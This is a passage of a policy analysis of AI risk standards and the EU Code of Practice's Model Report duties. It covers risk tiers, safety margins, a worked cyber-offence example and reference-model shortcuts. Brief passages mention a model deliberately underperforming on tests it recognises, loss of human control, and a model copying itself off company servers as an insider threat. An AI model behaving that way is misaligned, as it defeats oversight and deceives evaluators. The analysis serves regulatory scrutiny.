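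The two bodies adopted the standard as EN 18286:2026 on July 12, 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Companies have some time to adapt, because the amended Act is expected to take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

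ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition, published in May. Adoption alone doesn't bring the presumption of conformity, because the standard's reference must also appear in the Official Journal. EN 18286 doesn't address frontier models as such. JRC notes that the Commission's request left out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, although the resulting standards should apply to high-risk systems built on them.

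### Standards that demand an argument

A standard can require a safety case, as UL 4600 does for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. The developer writes the case and an independent assessor examines it. UL 4600 has no universal pass mark either, but the developer has to defend the criterion it uses. Under a similar rule, the chatbot company would have to explain why a 3% success rate is acceptable, and a reader could reply that 3% of 100,000 is 3,000.

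UL 4600 also includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to consider, which reduce the risk of omissions like the rusting tank wall. After release, the developer tracks indicators that would show if claims in the safety case have stopped being true.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, first published in 2011 and revised in 2022, covers *assurance cases*, which can argue for security or reliability as well as safety. It requires an assurance case to have the same parts as a safety case, including explicit assumptions. The standard governs whether these parts are present and how they fit together, but not how good they are. An inspector could therefore treat the requirement to argue as a checklist item and confirm that a document conforms without finding it convincing.

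### Answers to the seven questions

1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and is it stated? The organisation sets it and has to establish criteria for it. Unlike a user of NIST's framework, it can't skip this step and still get a certificate.

2. Must the document assert that the risk is acceptable? Only internally, and in effect. A manager must accept the remaining risks, but the organisation need not publish that decision or defend it to outsiders.

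3. Must it give reasons linking the evidence to that assertion? No. The Statement of Applicability has to justify including or excluding controls, which is a different matter.

4. Is the evidence fixed by rule or chosen by the developer? The standard fixes many of the records, such as the risk assessment and the internal audit results. The developer chooses the tests of the AI system and decides what counts as passing.

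5. Must it name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail? No. The organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but it doesn't have to list in advance the facts that would overturn its decision to accept a risk.

6. Does anyone independent test the reasoning? An outside auditor tests the management system, including the reasons in the Statement of Applicability. This is essentially a procedural audit.

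7. Can anyone stop a release if the reasoning fails? The organisation's managers can. The certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate, which hurts if customers insist on one, but the company may still release its model the same afternoon.

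## The justification of acceptable risk in the EU Model Report

Developers that sign the EU Code must explain in a *Model Report* why the risks they accept are acceptable. They write one for each covered model and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without giving this explanation.

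### The duty in Article 55

The Code adds detail to Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of them. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they wrote the chapter for only about five to 15 companies.

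CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55. Developers must test their models to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. Article 55 sets no limit on risk and doesn't require a written argument, so it is unclear how much mitigation is enough. The Code requires developers to reduce every systemic risk to an acceptable level and explain to the AI Office why that level is acceptable.

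CSET describes the benefit of signing the Code as a "presumption of conformity", which harmonised standards also bring. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the Code, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it helps to demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it. Developers that don't sign must comply with Article 55 in some other way. Meta had said by July 2025 that it would not sign, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour such companies will have to show.

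### Four steps to a decision

A signatory first writes a *Safety and Security Framework*, a company-wide document that describes how it manages systemic risk and decides which risks to accept. In the Model Report, the signatory then applies the Framework to a particular model. Before releasing the model in the EU, it goes through a four-step cycle, which Samwald and colleagues set out in Commitments 1 to 4.

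The developer must first identify the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; cyber offence; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk might lead to harm.

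In the second step, analysis, the developer gathers background information such as incident records and forecasts, tests the model, traces how it could cause harm, and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, calls this a major advance because companies had typically only compared a model's test scores with a capability threshold, without estimating the resulting risk.

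The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and returns to risk identification, which makes sense because safeguards can have side effects. For instance, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the rule against proceeding

The acceptance decision depends on *risk tiers*, levels that the developer defines in its Framework. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must meet three conditions:

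- They describe what the model can do. A developer may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, but it can't leave capabilities out.
- They are measurable, so the developer needs a test that shows which tier a model is in.
- At least one tier lies beyond what the model has reached. Otherwise a model could climb past the top of the scale, and the developer would have no line left to check it against.

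For risks outside the compulsory four, a developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to justify how its use of the tiers *ensures* that the risks are acceptable. This argument is separate from the later one about a particular model. A company that sets its threshold at a score of 50% on a hacking test has to explain why it didn't choose 20%. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 let an organisation write down a risk tolerance without defending it.

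When the developer compares a model with the tiers, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for three sources of uncertainty. The risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do (*under-elicitation*). The safeguards may fail because somebody gets around them or switches them off. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and does not specify its size.

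Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must correct this before proceeding and, as necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### What the Model Report has to argue

Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", is the centre of the Model Report. The developer must provide:

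1. a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins;
2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
3. a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders such as governments or independent evaluators influenced the decision.

The justification is the most important item. Unlike the demonstration in NIST's MEASURE 2.6, it requires a named company to give a named regulator its reasons in writing. The description of the decision may also reveal that the company went ahead despite evaluators' doubts, which is information that safety cases often lack.

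Together with the surrounding measures, Measure 7.2 covers nearly every part of a safety case.

| Part of a safety case | Counterpart in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | Risk tiers or other criteria in the Framework (Measure 4.1) |
| Main claim | The systemic risks from this model are acceptable (7.2) |
| Argument | The justification of the tiers (4.1) and of the conclusion about the model (7.2) |
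| Evidence | Test results, risk estimates, descriptions of safeguards and outside evaluators' reports (7.3 and 7.4) |
| Assumptions | How people will use the model and build it into other software (7.3) |
| Safety margin | Allowance for change, error and failing safeguards (4.1 and 7.2) |
| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions that would undo the justification (7.2) |

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The first example of such grounds is that one of the conditions listed as defeaters has come true. The other examples are material changes in the model's abilities or uses, serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model, and new findings that cast doubt on the original tests. Because these other grounds don't depend on the list, a developer can't avoid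 the duty by leaving a condition off it.

The update requires a full new round of the four steps. If the developer changes the model, it must complete the round before releasing the change. If the cause is external, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". The extra time is understandable because developers cannot predict when outsiders will discover something, but the model may stay in use in the meantime.

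### A worked example: cyber offence

The European Commission text defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by making them much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out. Suppose a developer measures this risk with 200 exercises, each requiring the model to break into a simulated company network without human help. The figures are invented. The Framework defines three tiers.

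| Tier | Exercises solved | What the developer will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Release the model |
| 2 | From 20% to just under 50% | Release it only with safeguards that stop at least 90% of requests for help with attacks |
| 3 | 50% or more | Keep it off the market |

The Framework justifies the 50% line by arguing that attackers still need an expert's help if a model fails in most break-in attempts. Experts are scarce, so such a model adds few new attackers. Above 50%, unskilled criminals could start to succeed without an expert.

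The testers switch off the safeguards, give the model hacking tools and try several ways of instructing it. It solves 60 of the 200 exercises, or 30%, which puts it in Tier 2. The developer then adds a safety margin in three parts:

- *Chance.* With 200 exercises, the true success rate could plausibly be 6 points higher than the measured one.
- *Under-elicitation.* Outside researchers once raised the score of the developer's previous model by 8 points with better instructions, so the same could happen again.
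- *Later improvements.* The developer plans to give the model new tools within six months and expects them to add 4 points.

The total is 30 + 6 + 8 + 4 = 48%, just inside Tier 2. With only 50 exercises and the same 30% score, the allowance for chance would have been 13 points and the total 55%, so the developer could not have drawn the same conclusion.

The main safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. In a trial it blocks 960 of 1,000 such requests, or 96%. Real attackers share their tricks, so the developer assumes that they would get through twice as often as its testers. The filter would then block 92% of requests, which is above the required 90%.

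The Model Report can now state its conclusion: the risk of cyber offence from this model is acceptable as long as people can reach it only through the developer's own service, with the filter on. It names two conditions that would defeat the conclusion:

- Someone gets the model, without its safeguards, to solve at least half of the exercises.
- A trick spreads that gets more than 10% of attack requests past the filter.

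Four months after release, university researchers publish software that lets the model work on several parts of a network at once. With it, the model solves 104 exercises, or 52%. This meets the first condition, so Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the Model Report. The new assessment puts the model in Tier 3, and the developer's Framework bars Tier 3 models from the market. Under Measure 4.2, the developer has to withdraw the model or make the risk acceptable again.

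A critical reader could have challenged the argument from the start. Many criminals don't mind which company they break into. If the model succeeds against 30% of networks, an attacker who gets past the filter and tries five of them has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of entering at least one. "Fails at most break-ins" is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, and the 50% line looks too high. The developer might answer that real companies have security staff who notice failed attempts, but the two sides would still be arguing about whether the model is safe.

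The list of defeaters also omits the possibility that a model might recognise the exercises as a test and deliberately do badly, which the Code's glossary includes under deception. The 8 points for under-elicitation come from experience with better instructions and do not measure how much a model is holding back. The developer's arithmetic could therefore be correct and still miss this danger.

### How a weak report could satisfy the wording

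The same developer could write a much thinner report that contains every item in Measure 7.2.

| Required item | A thin answer | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "The model scored 30%. This is Tier 2, which our Framework treats as acceptable with safeguards." | Whether this model's safeguards work, and why the line is at 50% |
| Safety margin | "We allowed 5 points for uncertainty." | Why 5 points is enough |
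| Conditions for failure | "A material change in the model's capabilities." | How large a change, and on which test |
| Decision | "The head of research approved the release. No outside party influenced the decision." | Whether anyone inside objected |

The AI Office could reply that this is not a "detailed" justification. It would have a good case, but the Code doesn't define the word, and smaller companies may give less detail to fit their capacity.

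Other measures set a minimum for what a developer must report. Measure 7.3 requires the results of all relevant tests, an account of how testers ran and scored them, and samples of the model's output. The Framework must also contain some justification of the 50% line. A determined reader could use this material to reconstruct the missing argument, or to find that it doesn't work. But leaving that task to the reader shifts the burden of proof from the developer to the AI Office.

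### What a safety case would add

A safety case and a Model Report differ most obviously in structure. In a safety case, a smaller claim without evidence shows up as a gap, whereas a Model Report can present 100 pages of results and three pages of justification without connecting them. The Code does require an explanation in one case, when a developer relies on its model being as safe as an earlier one. The developer then has to justify how both models meet the criteria for such a comparison.

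The developer also sets the acceptance criteria. It has to do so in advance, which CSET considers a safeguard because the developer can't then adjust its tolerance when it wants to release a model. This is only partly right, because a developer can update its Framework as long as it records what it changed and why. The company in the example could raise its limit from 50% to 60% after the researchers' discovery and argue that the risk is acceptable after all. The AI Office would at least see the change, and the company would have to justify the new limit.

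The Code also doesn't define "acceptable" by any independent standard. The glossary defines acceptance criteria as those that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, and under Measure 4.1 signatories are expected to justify that their criteria ensure acceptable risk, which is circular. British defence projects have an independent standard in the duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, points to aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He wants AI regulators to work towards such limits but concedes that they are still hard to define for all risks because AI risk management is young.

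Although the tiers must be measurable, Measure 3.4 lets a developer express its estimate of the probability and severity of harm in words, such as a score of "moderate". This may be better than inventing a percentage, particularly for a risk like loss of control, which has no accident statistics. But verbal scores are hard to combine, and the developer must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate one. It is unclear, for example, whether "moderate" cyber risk plus "moderate" manipulation risk is still moderate.

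The last difference is timing. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* guides Britain's nuclear inspectors in judging whether an operator's safety case shows that it meets the law. No inspector has to accept a Model Report before the model goes on sale. The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time of release, but may send the full version up to 15 business days late if the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. In that case the developer must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification and the conditions for failure but need not include the test results, so the office may have the conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

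Models that a company keeps for itself are another gap. Under *RA 3132 Issue 5*, a British rule for military air traffic equipment, work on the safety case starts at the beginning of the equipment's life. The EU Code requires some testing during development, but the first Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Papadatos notes that the AI Act does not cover models that a developer uses only for its own research. He considers this a crucial omission because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

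### How the drafters arrived at this wording

The drafters wanted developers to show results by methods of their own choosing. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 explains that a fixed set of safeguards could become outdated or even counterproductive, and that an "outcome-based approach is likely most effective". The drafters also wanted to avoid an overly rigid process for assessing risk. If the rules don't say which safeguards are enough, it follows fairly naturally that developers have to justify the ones they choose.

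That draft came closer to a safety case than the final Code. Its Measure 5.3 called for a "clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the safety claims behind a release, which almost exactly describes the argument in a safety case. Several other passages were also stricter than the final Code.

| Subject | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Link between evidence and conclusion | A clear chain of reasoning | A detailed justification |
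| Tiers | At least one tier of unacceptable risk, with reasons | At least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |
| Conditions for failure | The report states them | The report states them, and an update follows if one comes true |

The change to the tiers may matter most, because a developer might be willing to enter a tier that its model has not yet reached. On the other hand, the final Code ties reassessment to the conditions for failure that the developer has listed. The second draft called for a new assessment after major changes or doubts, but didn't tie it to those conditions.

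The term "safety case" does not appear in the second draft's rules on frameworks, reports, risk assessment and safeguards, or in the ten Commitments of the final Code. The drafters adopted most of the parts of a safety case, but not the name or the body of practice that British engineers use to recognize a good one.

They also dropped the first draft's requirement that a company send the AI Office the same report it used for its own decision. Some respondents had warned that legal departments might then insist on strict approval before staff could even research systemic risks. The objection is plausible, because people write more frankly when no regulator will read the result. But without the requirement, a developer can decide first and write its justification for the AI Office afterwards.

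The second draft also proposed numerical targets, including one that 100% of identified risks should have a tier of unacceptable risk "with an explanation of how they were chosen". An inspector could have checked this by counting the explanations without reading them. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dropped the targets and tightened the reporting duties. Their principles warn against unnecessary proxy metrics and call for measures that companies cannot easily circumvent. They also wanted to recognise developers that achieve equal or better safety by less burdensome means. A developer can hardly prove this without an argument about outcomes. Lexis+ (2025), a legal information service, noted that the third draft gave companies more freedom in how they meet the Code's safety aims and asked them to define their own criteria for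 acceptable risk.

Some in industry still found the third draft too prescriptive. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to provisions that it calls overly complex, inflexible or beyond what the AI Act requires, and argues that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. Other critics think companies have too much freedom. CSET regrets the lack of outside limits on risk. It also regrets that developers have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only in some cases, so independent researchers may never see the argument in a Model Report.

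The two complaints are compatible. A developer may find the paperwork heavy while outsiders find the central judgement too loose, because most of the work goes into producing evidence and the Code sets few standards for the reasoning. The drafters mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but still consider the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

### Answers to the seven questions

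1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk, and is it stated? The developer sets it and must state it in its Framework, using measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks. Unlike an organisation that follows NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, it also has to justify its choice.

2. Must the document assert that the risk is acceptable? Yes. The developer has to make this claim to the AI Office for every covered model.

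3. Must it give reasons linking the evidence to that assertion? Yes, in a detailed justification. The Code doesn't prescribe a structure for the argument or a standard for judging whether it succeeds.

4. Is the evidence fixed by rule or chosen by the developer? Both. Every developer must test its model, study how harm could arise and estimate the risk, and the Code contains further numerical and documentary rules. The developer chooses the particular tests and methods, which have to be at least state of the art.

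5. Must it name the conditions under which the conclusion would fail? Yes, if they are reasonably foreseeable. When one of them comes true, the developer has to reassess the model and update the report.

6. Does anyone independent test the reasoning? Not necessarily. Outside evaluators test many of the models, but their task is to find out what a model can do. The AI Office can examine the justification, though it doesn't have to approve it.

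7. Can anyone stop a release if the reasoning fails? The developer must stop itself if it finds the risk unacceptable. The AI Office has enforcement powers under the AI Act, but a developer doesn't have to wait for its verdict before releasing a model.

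## Fixed requirements in the EU Code of Practice

The justification in a Model Report rests on test results, risk estimates and safeguards, and the EU Code gives developers less freedom over these than over the reasoning. Samwald and colleagues put most of the detailed rules into four appendices, which cover risks, models similar to an earlier one, testing and security. Some of the rules set time limits that an inspector could easily check. Others let the developer either follow them or justify an alternative.

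### Four compulsory risks

Every signatory has to assess the same four risks, whatever its model is for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4 defines them broadly. Chemical or nuclear harm includes accidents as well as attacks, and loss of control covers any case where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Manipulation can target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

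A developer must assess each of these risks, even if it then argues that the risk is low. It has more freedom with other risks. The Code gives examples to consider, including major accidents, loss of privacy and harm to animals, and the developer decides which of them its model poses. It can drop a risk by arguing, for instance, that the risk isn't specific to the most capable models or can't spread at scale.

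Appendix 1.3 adds 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as the number of users. These work like the hazard lists in UL 4600. One of them is the ability to recognise an evaluation, so an author who worked through the list would have noticed the danger missing from the earlier hacking example, that a model might deliberately do badly on its tests.

### Rules for the tests

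Under Appendix 3, tests must have *internal validity* (the results are accurate in the test setting), *external validity* (the results are a good guide to what the model does elsewhere) and *reproducibility* (other people can get the same results). Developers can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. In the hacking example, the developer could note that the simulated company networks had no security staff to notice failed break-ins, so that readers can consider how much this matters.

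Testers also have to elicit the model's full capabilities. They must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario and give the model the tools that its users are likely to give it. Safeguards must be tested more thoroughly the more the acceptance decision relies on them. The hacking model was acceptable only with its filter on, so that filter needs more thorough testing than one that backs up another safeguard.

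The appendix also states that testers should have relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a strict minimum, but a developer that allows five days for a new kind of test will struggle to show that this is enough.

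The same standards apply to independent external evaluators, whom a developer normally has to involve. It may do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. After a failed search, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In the hacking example, the score with its safety margin was 48%, against a limit of 50%, so adding another three points for the missing evaluators would have kept the model off the market.

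Developers also run lighter tests that don't have to meet these standards. They run them at set points in a model's life, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the results determine whether more extensive tests are necessary.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report the testers' access and resources, as well as their methods and results. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick the flattering ones. But five samples can miss a problem. If a broken tool spoiled half of the 200 hacking exercises, five samples would include a spoiled one 97% of the time. If it spoiled one in ten, they would include one only 41% of the time. Fifty samples would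 raise that 41% to above 99%, so the AI Office's right to ask for more matters a good deal.

### A six-month clock and an attacker with a budget

A developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report, based on a full new assessment, at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The earlier duty to update depends on someone noticing that the justification may no longer hold. With a fixed deadline, developers also catch gradual changes, such as customers building a model into more powerful software over time.

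A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Excusing unchanged models is a little odd, because attackers can learn new ways past the same filter. The developer would then have to update the report, but only once it became aware of the problem.

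Developers set most of the limits in the EU Code themselves, but the drafters set one for security. Each developer writes a *Security Goal* that specifies which attackers its security must withstand. These must include a group roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group starts with major infrastructure for cyber-attacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers. It must cover state hackers only if the developer expects attacks from them.

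This reference attacker supports an assumption in the hacking example, where the risk was acceptable as long as people could reach the model only through the developer's own service. A thief who copied the model could run it without the filter. The claim that nobody will steal the model is hard to test, but a company could hire ten experts for a few months and see how far they get. The security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

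### Follow the rule, or argue for an alternative

Appendix 4 pairs each of its 25 security objectives with listed measures. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) in storage and transit. The matching measure is encryption of a stated strength, with the keys stored on a particular kind of security chip. Under Measure 6.2, a developer may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitute in its Model Report. A company could keep its keys on a different device, for instance, but it would have to explain why they are just as hard to steal there.

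This "follow or justify" rule saves effort for developers, who don't have to justify using a standard measure, and for the AI Office, which can concentrate on the exceptions. Even a developer that follows the whole list must still explain how its measures together meet the Security Goal, because it could implement all 25 and remain vulnerable to the ten professionals.

Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk inside the company, uses *presumed compliance* instead. It sets a general requirement that the company must clearly assign four responsibilities across its organisation, then describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure if it is appropriate to the risks.

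| Responsibility | Arrangement that earns the presumption |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run those activities |
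| Assuring the board that it is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

A company with another structure can still comply, but it has to show that its structure works. An inspector could confirm most of the standard arrangement from an organisation chart, but the chart wouldn't show whether the chief risk officer ever wins a disagreement with the head of research. Even so, separating the two jobs makes it more likely that somebody will challenge the safety argument before the AI Office sees it.

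The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that Measure 8.1 needs more clarification than the two other measures on internal responsibility, and offers a detailed checklist for it. The checklist should help companies that want certainty, but it may also make them less willing to try other structures, including better ones.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

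Developers often release a model that differs little from the last one. To save them from repeating all the work, Appendix 2 lets them argue by comparison with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt from both conditions. The developer must always know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

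The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- There is no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, that points to a material increase in risk.

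If a model passes, its developer doesn't need to use external evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If it passes for every risk, the developer doesn't need to provide the six-monthly updates either. The developer must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and send a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

The weak point is the allowance for minor increases, because they add up. Suppose outside evaluators have thoroughly tested a model that solves 40 out of 100 short hacking puzzles. Its developer then releases ten successors, each solving two more puzzles than the last, and uses the previous model as the reference each time. Each increase looks minor, so no outside evaluator has to test any of the ten, even though the last one solves 60 puzzles, which is hardly similar to 40.

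It is unclear whether the Code permits such a chain. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the *full* assessment, and a successor that skipped external evaluation arguably hasn't. The rule for reference models that lose their status supports this strict reading because it requires developers to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full process. On that reading, the developer must compare all ten successors with the original model, and later ones soon stop qualifying for the shortcut. But Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly bar a model that used the shortcut from being the reference for the next one.

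Even on the looser reading, the chain doesn't let a model exceed the developer's own risk tiers. Every model needs a new acceptance decision, and a 50% limit stays at 50% however gradually the models approach it. But the chain weakens the evidence for that decision. In the earlier example, outside researchers raised a model's score by 8 points by giving it better instructions. A company that relies on its own testers for ten releases may never discover such a gap.

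Appendix 2 provides another safeguard by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. With 100 puzzles, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two models' scores by about 7 points. The test can therefore detect the 20-point gap between the first and last models, but not a two-point step. Applied strictly, the requirement means that a test that can't distinguish a score of 40 from 42 can't show that the new model is no more capable. The developer would need a much longer test, and ought to include the original model in it.

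If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. The delay could add up in a chain where each model uses the previous one as its reference. If each successor kept its own status until its six months ran out, the developer of the tenth would have five years. The AI Office would have a good argument against this delay, because the first model's loss of status would probably be a reasonable ground for doubting all the others. It would be simpler to require that every reference model has had external evaluation.

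### Words that move the rules

Many of the fixed rules use one of three terms, which the Code's glossary defines in relation to each other. *Best practice* is what developers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. *State of the art* is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. *Appropriate* means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. According to the Code's introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

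Under these definitions, a duty can change while its wording stays the same. In the hacking example, university researchers published software that raised the model's score from 30% to 52%. Before then, a developer could have tested its models without such software and still used state-of-the-art methods. Afterwards, the same test would probably break the rule. The Code therefore doesn't need an amendment for each new technique, but an inspector needs to know the current research to apply these rules.

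"Best practice" is the weakest of the three terms because it depends on what the regulated companies accept. If they all stopped running an expensive test, that test might no longer count as best practice. "State of the art" is harder to weaken because researchers outside the companies help to set it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office enforces the rules against definitions it has little power over. She writes that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions.

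That claim is a little too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method. They must give the AI Office this information if it asks. The public taxonomy of such choices that Martino Lena proposes would still be useful, because Measure 10.1 gives outsiders no access to these records.

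### What the public sees

The AI Office receives much more than the public does.

| Reader | What the developer provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, automatically | The full Framework and Model Report | Redactions in the Model Report only where national security law requires them |
| AI Office, on request | Detailed descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards, and the reasons for key choices | The developer may compile the reasons when asked |
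| The public | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | Only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Developers submit the full documents through a confidential online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The public summaries may omit commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the developers' safeguards. Developers do not need to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

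Under Measure 10.2, the summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The measure doesn't mention the reasons for proceeding, so a company could state in its published summary that its model scored 30% and has a filter, without explaining why it considers that acceptable.

Outside researchers can fill part of this gap. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Under its disclosure policy, a developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The access requirement also doesn't apply to similarly safe models, so a long chain of them would leave the public with very little information.

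### Companies that don't sign

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks). METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, names Meta as one such company.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that such companies have to describe in detail how they comply, for instance with a *gap analysis* comparing their own measures with the Code's. For Meta, this could mean stating that it uses no safe reference models, or that a different body does the work of the risk committee, and then arguing that the result is just as good. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code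 also informs the Commission's assessment of such alternatives, as CSET expected, so the Commission may still judge Meta's measures against the Code even though Meta rejected it.

The arrangement resembles "follow or justify" applied to the whole Code. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that non-signatories may face more requests for information and access to their models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Since non-signatories submit their explanations through the same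 confidential platform, outsiders can't easily tell whether their alternatives are as strict.

### Too heavy, or soon out of date?

Companies complain that rules this detailed are a burden. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and responsibilities. A second objection is that overly specific rules become obsolete. Vague ones, however, leave companies unsure what to do, a dilemma that Prović (2025) describes in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief written with Lisa Soder. Prović, who works for the AI Office, considers the Code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary frameworks.

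The complaint about company structures is only partly fair, because Measure 8.1 allows other arrangements. Developers can also reuse assessments that are still appropriate, and one report can cover several closely connected models. But the burden depends on how many companies the rules cover. The drafters had five to 15 in mind, and they warn, in the statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models may pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. Prović counted about 33 models above it in July 2025, though several may belong to the same company.

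The moving definitions help keep the Code's required methods current, but its fixed numbers can become outdated. Twenty business days may become too long for routine tests that AI agents can run overnight, or too short for models that take weeks to complete a task. The reference attacker could also become too weak. If AI tools allow three criminals to do the work of ten professionals, many more groups will match the description and the best-funded ones will exceed it. But developers must include other attackers they expect, so a company's Security Goal should rise even if the glossary stays the same. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between.

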